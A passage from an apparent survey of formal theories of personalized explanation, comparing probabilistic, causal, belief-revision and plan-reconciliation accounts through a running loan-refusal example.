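Chajewska and Halpern agree with Gärdenfors that an explanation depends on what someone knows, but they show that his two conditions accept too many statements as explanations. The worst case is the explanandum joined to an unrelated claim. Suppose someone tells Ana, "The lender refused you, and this coin landed heads." She did not know about the coin, so she did not know the whole statement. Because the statement also makes the refusal certain, it gets the highest possible score, the same as the default. One could admit only certain kinds of answer, such as diseases when the question is about symptoms, but then the theory would need an account of where the restriction comes from.

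Irrelevant additions also do not lower an explanation's score. "You have a default, and your file arrived on a Tuesday" scores as well as "you have a default", because the day does not affect the probability of a refusal.

The conditions also do not depend on how likely the explanation is to be true. Chajewska and Halpern imagine a common disease and a rare one that are equally likely to produce a symptom in someone who has the disease. The two diseases have the same explanatory power, although a doctor would suspect the common one. If only 1% of applicants had an address mismatch, a mismatch would still explain Ana's refusal as well as a default does, but after the refusal she would give a default a probability of about 0.96 and a mismatch about 0.05. This objection matters less when somebody who has seen the file tells Ana the answer, since she then has little reason to rely on her own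 estimate.

An effect can also raise the probability of its cause without explaining it. If a doctor says that David has a certain disease, and Bob asks why he has it, "because he has the symptoms" is a poor answer, although the symptoms make the disease more likely. Similarly, suppose Ben has seen Ana's default but not yet the lender's decision, and asks why she has a default. If he had not seen the default, he would give it a probability of 0.2, and learning of the refusal would raise that to about 0.69. If raising the probability were enough to explain something, the refusal would explain the default, even though the default happened first.

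Gärdenfors accepted that symptoms explain a disease in his sense, but he did not call this a *causal* explanation, which had to meet a further condition. Chajewska and Halpern think all explanations are causal, and distinguish explaining a fact from explaining a belief. The symptoms do not explain why David has the disease, but they explain why the doctor believes he has it, since noticing them caused the belief.

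An explanation can get the causal direction right and still fail. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* argues against Gärdenfors with Salmon's example of a cisgender man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. The pills may make this less surprising to someone who knows that they prevent pregnancy but not whether men can become pregnant. Pills do prevent pregnancy in general, but they made no difference in this man's case.

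### The most probable explanation

Researchers in artificial intelligence had often dropped the idea of surprise instead. In Judea Pearl's 1988 version, an explanation is the complete description of the world that is most probable given the evidence. This is more like a diagnosis than an answer to a puzzled person.

Chajewska and Halpern compare the approaches with a bag of 100 coins. Ninety-nine of them land heads nine times out of ten, and the other lands tails nine times out of ten. Someone draws a coin at random, tosses it and gets tails. Under Gärdenfors's measure, the best explanation is that they drew the odd coin, because this raises the probability of tails from 0.108 to 0.9. Under Pearl's, the best explanation is that they drew an ordinary coin, because the probability of this is still about 0.92 after the toss. But that probability was 0.99 before the toss, and it is strange to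 explain a result by something the result made less likely.

Complete descriptions also make the answer depend on details that nobody asked about. In an example of Pearl's, a patient with a certain symptom is healthy with probability 0.8 and has a fatal disease with probability 0.2. If healthy, the patient will take one of eight equally likely holidays next year. Once the descriptions include the holiday, each healthy future has probability 0.1, so the fatal disease, at 0.2, becomes the most probable explanation of the symptom.

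For Ana, the most probable descriptions after the refusal are low income with only a default and low income with only a mismatch, each with a probability of 0.44. If the lender divided defaults into unpaid cards and unpaid loans, equally common and never found together, the description with each kind of default would have a probability of 0.22, and the one with the mismatch would be the most probable. Every description includes her low income because this approach does not remove what the explainee already knows.

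Chajewska and Halpern propose keeping both explanatory power and prior probability. An explanation has to name something that causally precedes the explanandum, along with the causal mechanism if it is unknown. One explanation is at least as good as another if it scores at least as high on both measures. "You have a default" therefore ranks above the version with the Tuesday, which has the same power but a lower prior. For the stranger, the default alone has a power of 3.46 and a prior of 0.2, while the low income and default together have a power of 9.62 and a prior of 0.04. Neither ranks above the other, so the user has to choose between them.

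Their intended application was a program that explains its findings to a person, but for simplicity they assumed that the person knows exactly what the program knows. They called this assumption unrealistic and left a separate model of the user for later. Without that model, the program cannot account for Ana knowing less than the lender, let alone for the possibility that the program is wrong about what she knows.

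### Explanations as unknown causes

Halpern and Pearl also make explanation relative to what someone knows, but they require causation instead of a rise in probability. The definition below is their 2005 version, which Halpern revised in *Actual Causality* (2016). A *context* fixes the causal model's external inputs, and so determines the value of every variable. In the loan model, a context determines the three flags. The explainee's epistemic state is the set *K* of contexts they consider possible.

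An *actual cause* is an event that in fact contributed to another. The obvious test is whether the effect would have happened without it, but this fails when two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest and either match would have been enough. Without the first match, the forest would have burned anyway. Halpern and Pearl therefore allow changes to other variables as well. If *M* is the model, *u* the context and $\varphi$ the effect, *X* = *x* can be a cause only if there are other variables *W* and new values *x'* and *w'* such that

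$$(M, u) \models [X \leftarrow x',\; W \leftarrow w']\,\neg\varphi.$$

This means that the effect would not occur in that context if *X* were *x'* and *W* were *w'*. If the second arsonist had not dropped a match, the forest would have burned only if the first had dropped one. To rule out cases where the changes to *W* alone prevent the effect, the effect must still occur when *X* keeps its actual value, under any combination of those changes. A *sufficient cause* passes the same test but may include unnecessary parts, such as the sneeze in "the arsonist dropped a match and sneezed".

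*X* = *x* is then an explanation of $\varphi$ relative to *K* if it meets four conditions:

- $\varphi$ is true in every context in *K*, so the explainee regards it as established.
- *X* = *x* is a sufficient cause of $\varphi$ in every context in *K* where *X* = *x* is true.
- No smaller part of *X* = *x* would do.
- *X* = *x* is true in some contexts in *K* and false in others, so the explainee considers it possible but does not know it.

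If either match is enough to start the fire and the explainee doesn't know who dropped a match, each arsonist's match is an explanation. Suppose instead that the wood is wet and needs both matches. If nothing else could have started the fire, the explainee can work out that both arsonists dropped matches, and there is nothing left to explain. If lightning could also have started it, one arsonist may have dropped a match without starting the fire, so neither match is an explanation by itself, but the two together are. Halpern and Pearl remark that naming one arsonist would only start a search for the accomplice.

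Symptoms no longer explain diseases, because removing a symptom would not remove the disease. The birth control pills are harder to exclude. Suppose a model has one variable for the man's sex and another for the pills, and either is enough to prevent a pregnancy. The case then has the same structure as the two arsonists in the dry forest, so the pills count as a cause. Halpern and Pearl mention a more general test in which the modeller lists the allowed settings. A modeller could leave out any setting in which this man can become pregnant, but would have to know to do so.

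### Truth in Ana's case

After the letter, Ana considers three combinations of flags possible:

$$K = \{(1,1,0),\ (1,0,1),\ (1,1,1)\}.$$

The lender refuses her in all of these contexts. A default is a cause of the refusal in both contexts where she has one. In (1,1,0), removing it would get her the loan. In (1,1,1), removing it would get her the loan only if the mismatch were also removed. She has no default in (1,0,1), so she does not already know about the default. It therefore meets all four conditions. Her low income does not, because it is true in every context.

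By the same reasoning, an address mismatch meets all four conditions, even though Ana's address does match. The conditions depend only on what Ana considers possible, and she considers a mismatch just as possible as a default. In Halpern and Pearl's basic definition, an explanation is something that would be a cause if it were true. They note that people usually expect an explanation to be true as well, and that adding the actual context to the definition would require this.

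| Statement to Ana | Gärdenfors | Halpern and Pearl, 2005 | The same, with truth required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | No | No | No |
| Default | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Address mismatch | Yes | Yes | No |
| Low income and default | Yes | No | No |
| Default, and the file arrived on a Tuesday | Yes | No | No |
| Refusal, and a coin landed heads | Yes | No | No |

Requiring an explanation to be true has a large effect on anyone who uses the definition to write letters, because without that requirement a mismatch would satisfy Ana just as well as the real reason. Halpern and Pearl write that the requirement would have no significant effect on their own discussion. With it, the definition has two parts that protect her from convincing falsehoods: the actual context, which determines which statements are true, and *K*, which determines which of them would be news to her.

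### Partial explanations

Many ordinary explanations do not meet Halpern and Pearl's conditions. In their example from Gärdenfors, someone asks why Victoria is tanned and hears that she went to the Canary Islands. She might have gone there in bad weather and tanned at a salon, so the trip is not a cause of the tan in every context where she went. The full explanation is that she went and it was sunny. Halpern and Pearl call the trip alone a *partial explanation*. Its *goodness* is the probability that the trip explains the tan, given that she went and is tanned. If the explainee is 90% sure that it was sunny, the goodness is 0.9.

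A partial explanation can have high goodness and still be almost useless. If the explainee thinks there is a tiny chance that the forest burned without oxygen, the presence of oxygen is a partial explanation of the fire with a goodness close to 1. But forests with plenty of oxygen rarely burn, so its explanatory power is low. Halpern and Pearl measure explanatory power as the probability beforehand, given the proposed explanation, that the event would happen and the explanation would be a cause of it. A falling barometer has high power as an explanation of rain by Gärdenfors's measure, since rain often follows, but none by Halpern and Pearl's, because pushing the needle back up would not stop the rain.

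The power of the default is 1 for Ana, since she knows that her income is low, and 0.36 for the stranger. Halpern and Pearl give no rule for combining an explanation's power, goodness and probability, and they note that more powerful explanations are usually less probable.

Whether an explanation exists can also depend on which variables the modeller includes. Halpern and Pearl describe a television that has sound but no picture. The owner knows that a faulty tube would cause this, but also that the picture sometimes disappears for no known reason. The missing picture then has no complete explanation, but if the modeller adds a variable for the unknown reason, that variable becomes one. They compare this to attributing mysterious events to gods or naming a cluster of symptoms. A lender could do the same to Ana by adding a variable called "risk profile" between her flags and the decision.

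### The 2016 version

In *Mathematical Explanations*, Halpern (2024) restates the revised definition from his book. *K* may now include cases in which the explanandum did not happen, and two conditions replace the single one about causes. First, setting *X* to *x* must bring about $\varphi$ in every case in *K*. Second, in every case in *K* where *X* = *x* and $\varphi$ are both true, at least one part of *X* = *x* must belong to a cause of $\varphi$. No smaller part of *X* = *x* may meet both conditions, and the explainee must consider it possible that *X* = *x* and $\varphi$ are both true. Halpern also changed the test for causes, so that one can hold other variables fixed only at their actual values.

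Two arsonists each drop a lit match in a dry forest, and either match is enough to burn it down. Under this test, neither match is a cause by itself, because the forest would have burned without it. The cause is both matches together. Each match is still an explanation by itself, because it is part of that cause and is enough to start the fire. An explanation can therefore be smaller than a cause.

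The revision does not change whether the default explains the refusal to Ana, but it does change what counts as a complete explanation for the stranger. In the 2005 version, the stranger's *K* contains the four combinations of flags that lead to a refusal. The default is a cause in each of them where it occurs, so "she has a default" is a complete explanation, although the stranger still does not know what else was wrong. In the 2016 version, *K* can contain all eight combinations. A default does not guarantee a refusal across all eight, so a complete explanation has to name two flags. This seems the better result, for the reason Halpern and Pearl gave about the arsonists. If told only about the default, the stranger would still ask about the other flag.

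The default is still a partial explanation, and two probabilities measure how good it is. The default is part of a cause in every refusal where the stranger's applicant has one, so the first probability is 1. The second, the probability that adding a default would lead to a refusal, is 0.36.

### Known facts in an explanation

Gärdenfors's test and Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition both require an explanation to tell the recipient something new, but they differ on whether it can include parts the recipient already knows. "Your income is low and you have a default" passes Gärdenfors's test for Ana because she did not already know all of it. It does not meet Halpern and Pearl's definition because the default alone would be enough. People also say "that explains it" about a fact they have just learned, which is no longer new to them. Halpern and Pearl count the fact as an explanation relative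 to what the person knew before learning it.

The requirement causes trouble when the unknown part is a mechanism. For explainees who are unsure of the causal model, Halpern and Pearl extend the definition to pairs that consist of a causal statement and a particular fact. An explanation for someone who knows nothing about paresis could then include both how syphilis leads to it and the fact that the patient had syphilis. But the extended definition still requires the explainee to be unsure of the particular fact. Taken literally, it gives Carl no explanation, because he knows every flag in Ana's file and lacks only the rule. It would also exclude Halpern and Pearl's opening case, in which someone knows about Mr Johansson's job but not about asbestos. The obvious repair is to require only that the explainee not know the pair as a whole.

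*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* rejects the requirement altogether. In one of its examples, a man arrives late to meet a friend whose birthday he forgot the week before. He knows his lateness is one reason the friend is cross, but wonders whether the birthday is another. "Because you were late" gives him a cause he already knew, but it is still a good answer because he can infer from it that the birthday was not a reason. A theory that represents this needs to model both what the words mean and what he concludes from the speaker's choice of words.

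Halpern relaxed the requirement in the 2016 version, where an explanation that the explainee could already infer from the explanandum still counts but is *trivial*. A nontrivial explanation can also include parts that the explainee already knows. Halpern gives the example of explaining why 4373 is the sum of two squares. The number is prime and leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and by a theorem of Fermat's, every such prime is the sum of two squares. Halpern assumes that the explainee knows the theorem and the remainder but not that the number is prime. The remainder still belongs in the explanation because the explainee knows that a prime with a different remainder would not be the sum of two squares, but is unsure whether 4373 would be if it were not prime. Mathematical facts are true in every possible world, so Halpern has to add impossible worlds to *K* to represent an explainee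 who does not know that 4373 is prime.

### Contrasts, actions and beliefs

The definitions so far take a single fact as the explanandum, although people often have an alternative in mind. Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) extends the 2005 definition to questions of the form "why this rather than that?" and "why this here, but that there?" An explanation becomes a pair of values, one for what happened and one for the alternative. Miller imagines a program that identifies insects and spiders from features such as the number of legs, and labels a spider with seven legs "unknown". If someone asks why the label was not "spider", the answer is the pair ⟨7 legs, 8 legs⟩.

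A question that compares two cases needs two epistemic states, one for each case. Suppose Ana asks why the lender refused her but approved her sister, who also has a low income. The answer is that Ana has a default and her sister does not. Ana's low income helped cause her refusal, but the answer leaves it out because her sister's income is low too. Miller requires the explainee to be unsure of both facts in the answer, but Ana knows the rule, so she can infer from the approval that her sister has no default. Miller runs into the same problem when comparing the seven-legged spider with a normal one. The explainee could infer that the normal spider has eight legs, but Miller cites the number anyway because of the contrast.

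Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, starts from what people can do with explanations of a model's predictions. He defines *sufficient* and *counterfactual* explanations in causal terms, and argues that the circumstances determine which kind reliably guides action. He then defines actual causes in terms of these explanations, whereas Halpern and Pearl define explanations in terms of actual causes. On Beckers's approach, whether an answer tells Ana what to change matters more than whether it surprises her.

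Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, restate the definition without structural equations. Roughly, *A* is a cause of *B* if there is some true statement *C* such that *B* would not have happened if *A* had been false and *C* still true. This works with any theory of counterfactuals, and *A* and *B* can be statements about what people believe. One could then say that Ana did not dispute her default because she believed her address was the problem, or explain that fact to somebody else. Halpern and Pass prove that the new definitions of cause and explanation agree with the 2016 ones wherever both apply, given a suitable choice of statements for *C*.

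The kind of statement allowed in *C* can change what counts as a cause. Halpern and Pass imagine a man in a room with a bomb that he can defuse by entering a 100-digit code. He runs away, and the bomb explodes. On the older definition, running away was a cause of the explosion, because he would have prevented it by entering the right code. When *C* can list only the values of particular variables, running away is a cause if he knew the code, but not if he would have entered the wrong digits.

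In *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024), Chockler and Halpern apply the 2016 definition to programs that label pictures. They keep the set *K* and grade a partial explanation by a pair of numbers, one for each of the two conditions about causes. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) also defines explanation relative to a set of contexts. But *K* can be any set of contexts and doesn't have to describe what a person believes. A researcher can fill it with possible images, just as an analyst can choose a reference distribution for Shapley values. The definition can therefore represent the explainee, but only if whoever uses it chooses a *K* that describes the explainee's beliefs.

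## When explainer and explainee hold different models

To apply Gärdenfors's definition or Halpern and Pearl's to Ana, the lender has to know what she believes, but it can only guess. She entered her income on the form, so she probably knows that it is low. But if a clerk confuses her with another applicant, the lender may tell her about her income and leave out the default. A theory with a single epistemic state can't describe this mistake, because one state can't represent both what Ana believes and what the lender thinks she believes.

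### Beliefs about beliefs

Shvo and colleagues give every agent its own epistemic state and a *revision operator*, a rule for how the agent's beliefs change when it accepts something new. In their notation, $B_i\varphi$ means that agent *i* believes $\varphi$, and $[\alpha]_i\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true once agent *i* has revised its beliefs by $\alpha$. The explanans $\alpha$ explains the explanandum $\beta$ to agent *i* if

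$$[\alpha]_i\,(B_i\beta \wedge \neg B_i\bot),$$

where $\bot$ is a contradiction. In words, after accepting $\alpha$, the agent believes $\beta$ and does not believe a contradiction. They shorten this to $Expl(i, \alpha, \beta)$. The explainer's estimate then gets a formula of its own. From agent *i*'s perspective, $\alpha$ explains $\beta$ to agent *j* if

$$B_i\,Expl(j, \alpha, \beta).$$

In the story of the wet floor, all three housemates believe that rain and a hole in the roof together make the floor wet. Mary also has beliefs about what Bob believes before she speaks to him:

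$$B_{Mary}B_{Bob}\,hole \;\wedge\; B_{Mary}B_{Bob}\neg rain \;\wedge\; B_{Mary}B_{Bob}\neg wet.$$

She concludes that "it rained" will explain the wet floor to him, although it contradicts two things she thinks he believes. Many older logical accounts would not allow this explanation, because they add the explanans to a fixed theory and require the result to be consistent. Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition doesn't allow it either, because it requires the explainee to consider the explanans possible.

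The difference matters for applicants who are sure of something false. Suppose Ana is certain that she has paid off every debt and that her address matches. The statement "You have a default on file" contradicts her beliefs. Under Shvo and colleagues' definition, it still explains the refusal if she accepts it and keeps believing that her income is low and that two flags lead to a refusal.

A recipient may not draw the conclusion an explainer intends. Suppose Bob believes that the roof leaks and the floor is dry. When he hears that it rained, he could conclude that the floor is wet, or he could keep believing it is dry by deciding that somebody must have mended the roof. The usual principles of belief revision permit either response, so Shvo and colleagues have to assume that the housemates in their example revise their beliefs sensibly. An explainer therefore needs to estimate how someone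 changes their mind as well as what they think now.

When the logic includes several agents, explanations can also be about beliefs. If Bob asks why Tom doesn't know that the floor is wet, Mary can answer that Tom thinks there is no hole. She can also look for a message that explains the floor to both men, or to only one of them, as when parents talk in terms their child won't follow. A lender could abuse this by citing "code 14", which would explain the refusal to an auditor but hide the reason from Ana.

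### Believing a fact and seeing why

Mary could also get Bob to believe that the floor is wet by telling him, "The floor is wet." This satisfies the definition but doesn't explain why the floor is wet. If Bob has already seen the floor, even "today is Tuesday" satisfies the definition, because he will still believe that the floor is wet after hearing it. Gärdenfors's contraction would rule out "today is Tuesday" but not "the floor is wet", because the second statement restores the belief that the contraction removed.

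Luo, Studer and Dastani (2023), in *Providing personalized Explanations*, require more of the explainee. They use *justification logic*, which records an agent's reasons for a belief along with the belief. An explanation is a tree that leads from premises to a claim, and the explainee understands it only if they can justify every premise and every step. Having some other reason to believe the claim is not enough. Bob has good reason to believe that the floor is wet because he has seen it, but that doesn't help him follow an argument from the rain and the hole.

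For Ana, the tree might start from "low income" and "recorded default", go on to "at least two flags" and end with "refused". She can justify both steps and the premise about her income, but not the default, so she does not yet understand the explanation. In this logic, hearing a premise doesn't give anyone a reason to believe it, so the lender has to connect the default to something she can already justify, such as a payment she remembers missing. This requirement is sensible if she doubts the record, but it seems too strict if she lacks only that fact and would take the lender's word for it, the situation that Shvo and colleagues' definition handles best.

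Being able to justify every step also doesn't guarantee seeing why something happened. Deducing a tower's height from its shadow could pass the test, so the logic would need a causal condition too. Agents in Luo and colleagues' model have only true beliefs, so the model can represent an explainee who is ignorant but not one who is mistaken, like Bob when he thinks the night was dry.

### Correcting someone's model of a robot

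Researchers in automated planning start from mistaken explainees. A planning program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, using a model that lists the starting situation, the goal, and the cost, preconditions and effects of each action. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, write $\mathcal{M}^R$ for the robot's model and $\mathcal{M}^H$ for the human's idea of that model. A plan that is the cheapest possible in $\mathcal{M}^R$ may look wasteful or impossible in $\mathcal{M}^H$. The robot then suggests corrections that turn $\mathcal{M}^H$ into a new model $\widehat{\mathcal{M}}$, in which its plan $\pi^*$ is optimal:

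$$C(\pi^*, \widehat{\mathcal{M}}) = C^*_{\widehat{\mathcal{M}}}.$$

The left side is the cost of the robot's plan in the corrected model, and the right side is the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. Every correction has to agree with the robot's own model, so the robot can't justify a detour by inventing an obstacle, though it can still be wrong about the world. *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2021), a longer treatment, adds that the human model is only the robot's approximation of what the person thinks.

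Their example is Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Consider three of its actions, *tuck*, *crouch* and *move*, and let each cost 1. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so the robot's cheapest plan is to tuck and then move. A person who expects it simply to move is missing three facts:

- **A**: moving requires a tucked arm.
- **B**: moving requires a lowered torso.
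- **C**: tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

The robot can mention any combination of these.

| Corrections | Cheapest plan in the person's model | Does "tuck, move" look optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| None | move | No, tucking seems pointless |
| A | tuck, move | Yes |
| B | crouch, move | No, it seems impossible |
| C | move | No, tucking seems pointless |
| A and B | tuck, crouch, move | No, it seems impossible |
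| A and C | tuck, move | Yes |
| B and C | tuck, move *or* crouch, move | Yes |
| A, B and C | tuck, move | Yes |

An explanation is *complete* if it makes the robot's plan look optimal to the person. The smallest complete explanation is A, but if the person later reads in the manual that the torso has to be down, they will know both A and B, and the plan will seem impossible. A *monotonic* explanation stays complete however many of the remaining differences the person learns about. The smallest monotonic explanations here are A with C, and B with C.

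The robot may also be unsure which model the person has. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on explainable planning, measures the *robustness* of an explanation by the total probability of the human models for which it works. Suppose the robot thinks that the person knows none of the three facts with probability 0.7, and already knows B with probability 0.3. Then A has a robustness of 0.7, C has 0.3, and A with C has 1. A monotonic explanation is guaranteed to work for people who know more about the robot than the robot assumed, but not for people who hold a false belief that the robot did not anticipate.

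The same method can be applied to the loan. An explanation is complete if it leads Ana to expect the refusal. Suppose the lender correctly believes that Ana thinks she has a low income, an address mismatch and no default. She already expects a refusal, so the smallest complete explanation is to say nothing, and she will try to correct an address that was already right. Completeness requires only that the explainee expect the decision, even if she expects it for the wrong reasons. The smallest monotonic explanation adds one fact, the default, which is the real reason for the refusal. Without it, Ana would expect an approval as soon as she learned that her address matched.

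*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions the demand for an optimal plan. Hybrid systems combine separate choices with continuous change, as when a robot chooses between rooms while its battery drains. No program can always find the optimal plan for such a system, so an explainer may have to settle for showing that a plan is good enough.

### Explaining routes through a damaged building

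Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested these explanations on people in a sequel with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. In one experiment, 22 students played a robot inside a damaged building. Each explained 12 routes to a teammate with an outdated map by marking changes on that map. Twelve students only had to show that the route was correct and optimal, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete.

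This shows that people can produce minimal explanations when asked. It is weak evidence that they would choose to explain by correcting a model, since the instructions told them to mark changes on a map. Many also wrote comments, and some compared the cost of the route with the costs of alternatives. A few left out facts that a teammate could work out by watching. For example, a teammate whose map shows a corridor as blocked doesn't need to be told it is clear after seeing the robot drive down it.

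In the other experiment, 27 people played a commander outside the building. They saw 12 maps, each with a route from the robot, and had to say whether the route was optimal or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. The robot replied with all the differences between its map and theirs, a minimally complete set of those differences, or only the differences that involved the actions in its plan. A large majority of those who asked for an explanation then judged the route correctly. They could also usually tell when an explanation had shown only that the route would work.

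A robot can avoid explaining itself by doing what the human expects, but this can mean taking a worse route. On average, the robot's own best routes had a plan cost of 5.5 and required 2.5 corrections to the human's map, while routes that were optimal on the human's map had a plan cost of 16 and required none. Compromise routes had a plan cost of 8.5 and required one correction. Participants still asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the route was optimal on their map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the scoring, which made people cautious, and partly to the effort of finding the best route oneself.

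The experimenters had given the participants their maps, so the robot knew exactly what each person believed about the building. The results therefore support correcting people's mistakes when the explainer already knows them. Every explanation in the second experiment was a list of map changes, so that experiment can't show whether another kind of explanation would have worked better.

### Finding out what the explainee thinks

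Outside an experiment, someone has to find out what the explainee believes. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) represents the explainer's uncertainty with probabilities and divides an explanation into statements for the explainee to add and statements to give up. If Ana were sure that her record is clean, the lender would add the default and ask her to give up "I have no defaults". But the paper assumes that the explainer already has the necessary probabilities, and leaves where they come from to future work.

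An explainer can estimate what a person knows from a conversation. The program in *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues* (2024) starts by treating every possible model of a person's knowledge as equally likely, then updates the probabilities as the two sides exchange arguments. For Ana, the lender could start with a probability of 0.25 for each of four possibilities: she knows about neither flag, only the income, only the default, or both. Suppose she calls and says, "I know my income is low, but that's only one flag." Someone who knew only about the income might say this with probability 0.8, someone who knew about both with probability 0.1, and nobody else would say it. Bayes's rule then raises the probability that she knows only about the income from 0.25 to 0.8 / 0.9, or about 0.89.

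These likelihoods differ between people, because some callers mention everything they know and others wait for questions. The method in *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (2025) therefore learns separate settings for each participant from earlier rounds of dialogue. In an experiment, the method's ranking of the possible models was closer to the participant's own ranking with personal settings than with generic ones. This is encouraging for an assistant that someone uses every day, but a lender that hears from Ana once has no earlier rounds to learn from.

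In Luo and colleagues' approach, the explainee instead marks each premise and conclusion of an explanation with a 1 if they can justify it and a 0 if they can't. If Ana accepts both premises but not the conclusion, the explainer learns that the step between them is the problem. If she rejects a premise as well, the explainer can't tell whether she would have followed the step. The explainer then chooses the explanation with the fewest parts she might be unable to justify, breaking ties by the fewest steps. The new explanation may elaborate on the point she couldn't justify or begin from a different starting point.

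They prove that this conversation ends with the explainee understanding the claim if the explainer knows at least one explanation the explainee can follow. The proof assumes that there are finitely many explanations to try and that the feedback is truthful, which it isn't when people say they understand just to end a conversation.

Other researchers avoid building an explicit model of the person. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) points out that users of assistive robots can't be expected to supply their whole mental model. Instead, it uses a large language model to predict, from the user's question, how the user's model differs from the robot's. For example, someone who asks why the robot is driving to the kitchen for a cup may think that the cup is on the table. This takes much less effort from the user, but it leaves no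 written estimate of the user's beliefs to check when the robot guesses wrong.

### Observers, addressees and recipients

Mary and Bob speak the same language, and the program that argues with people is also built on a shared vocabulary. *Heads or Tails* (Simmons, 2025) drops this assumption, although it is about simulation rather than explanation. It gives a condition for when a language model simulates a coin toss for an observer. The observer has a causal model of the coin, probabilities for its possible states and for interventions on it, a way of describing each situation to the language model in words, and a mapping $\tau$ from the language model's words back to states of the coin. The simulation succeeds if the outputs, mapped to coin states by $\tau$, have the same probabilities as in the observer's model.

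Suppose a language model answers "Heads" 51% of the time and "Tails" otherwise. By the exact definition, it simulates the coin for an observer who expects 51% heads, but not for one who expects a fair coin. The definition doesn't involve any change in the observer's beliefs, so it could not define explanation. But a theory of explanation could borrow the mapping $\tau$. Ben's $\tau$ maps "code 14" to a recorded default, while Ana's doesn't map it to anything. A logic in which both read the same formulas can't represent that difference.

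*Behavior-Driven Explainability* takes its definition from a 2022 framework by Fey, Fränzle and Drechsler. If the addressee's model of the system, $M_A$, and beliefs about the situation, $B_A$, do not account for an observation *T*, an explanation *X* fills the gap:

$$M_A,\; B_A + X \models T.$$

A counterfactual explanation can also overwrite some of the addressee's beliefs. In both cases *X* changes only $B_A$. Taken literally, this means no explanation exists for Carl, the clerk who had read Ana's whole file but did not know the rule, because the rule belongs in $M_A$.

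The program also leaves out the addressee when it computes an explanation. It searches a written specification for scenarios whose outcome includes *T* and whose circumstances overlap most with the case, without using $M_A$ or $B_A$. In one example, a processor raises an error because software tries to store a 32-bit word at address 34, which is not divisible by 4. An engineer who knew only that the address must be divisible by 4 would get the same explanation as one who knew only that the address was 34.

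*GFGE*, which separates the analyst's framework from the recipient's, takes a question, a context and an audience as inputs. The analyst's tools first collect evidence about the data, the model and its outputs. The audience affects only the last step, which selects and words the findings. That step may not add new claims, so tailoring the explanation to please the recipient can't introduce a falsehood that wasn't already in the evidence. However, the audience is only a symbol with no beliefs attached, so the program has no basis for choosing the default for Ana and the low income for Ben. If a recipient gives feedback, the program updates the question and the context but not its description of the audience.

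### Wrong estimates and what better ones cost

Shvo and colleagues describe three mistakes Mary could make about Bob. If she forgets that he was there when they found the hole, she tells him about both the hole and the rain, which is more than he needs. If she confuses him with Tom, she tells him only about the hole, and he still doesn't understand why the floor is wet. If she thinks he already knows the floor is wet, she doesn't explain anything. Shvo and colleagues call her beliefs *adequate* if she is right about which statements would explain the floor to him. This standard is modest, since she can be wrong about many other things he believes.

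Saying too much is usually the least harmful of these mistakes. Suppose the lender is 80% sure that a customer knows about her low income but not her default, and thinks that otherwise she knows about the default but not the income. Mentioning only the default has a robustness of 0.8, and adding her income raises it to 1 with a few more words. But for a plan with hundreds of relevant facts, an explanation that covers every possible explainee could make it hard for a person to find the one fact they need.

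People are also more likely to notice some of these mistakes than others. Bob will probably object if Mary explains the wet floor with a hole that he helped to find. But if Ana blames her address, she has no reason to object, because she thinks she understands. An explainer that waits for questions will therefore miss some of the people who most need an explanation.

Estimating a person's model more accurately takes work, because if there are *n* facts that they may or may not know, there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible models of their knowledge. That is 8 for the three flags, but more than a billion for 30 facts. Finding an explanation takes a lot of computation even when the explainer knows the person's model. In Chakraborti and colleagues' 2017 tests on block-stacking problems, the search for a minimally complete explanation took between 2 and 19 seconds when the models differed in three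 places. With ten differences, it took between 48 seconds and nearly two hours, and the explanations it found contained only two or three of the ten corrections.

The problem itself is difficult, although faster computers would shorten these times. The program has to search through sets of corrections and, for each one, check whether a better plan exists. *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* proves that deciding whether a sufficiently small explanation exists is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete. Computer scientists believe such problems are harder than NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

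An explainer can sometimes use one model for several people. Shvo and colleagues prove that if two agents have the same beliefs and would always revise them in the same way, then whatever explains a fact to one explains it to the other. No two applicants are that alike, but a lender could keep one profile for applicants, who know their own incomes, and another for clerks, who have seen the credit records, then adjust the profile for each person by asking a question or two. The lender would have to choose the questions carefully, because asking Ana whether she knows about her default would tell her that she has one.

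## Explainees with limited knowledge and computing power

A lender with a profile of what applicants and clerks already know still has to compare the things it could tell them. Jung and Nardelli (2020), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning*, measure the worth of an explanation in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. They represent what a user already grasps about a case by a *user summary*, *u*. This could be a feature that the user has noticed, or the output of a simple model that the user has in mind. If $\hat{y}$ is the model's prediction and *e* the explanation, its worth is the *conditional mutual information*

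$$I(e; \hat{y} \mid u) = E\left[\log_2 \frac{p(\hat{y}, e \mid u)}{p(\hat{y} \mid u)\,p(e \mid u)}\right].$$

This is the average number of bits by which the explanation reduces the user's uncertainty about the prediction. Chen and colleagues use the same quantity, but without *u*, to select features.

Suppose some users know whether one of the three flags is present and are waiting for the lender's decision. If that flag is present, learning a second one reduces their uncertainty from 0.94 to 0.58 bits on average. If it is absent, their uncertainty falls from 0.24 to 0.14 bits. Averaged over all applicants, the second flag reduces uncertainty by 0.2 × 0.37 + 0.8 × 0.10, or about 0.15 bits, while repeating the flag they know reduces it by 0. Without the user summary, each flag would have the same value for every user, about 0.10 bits.

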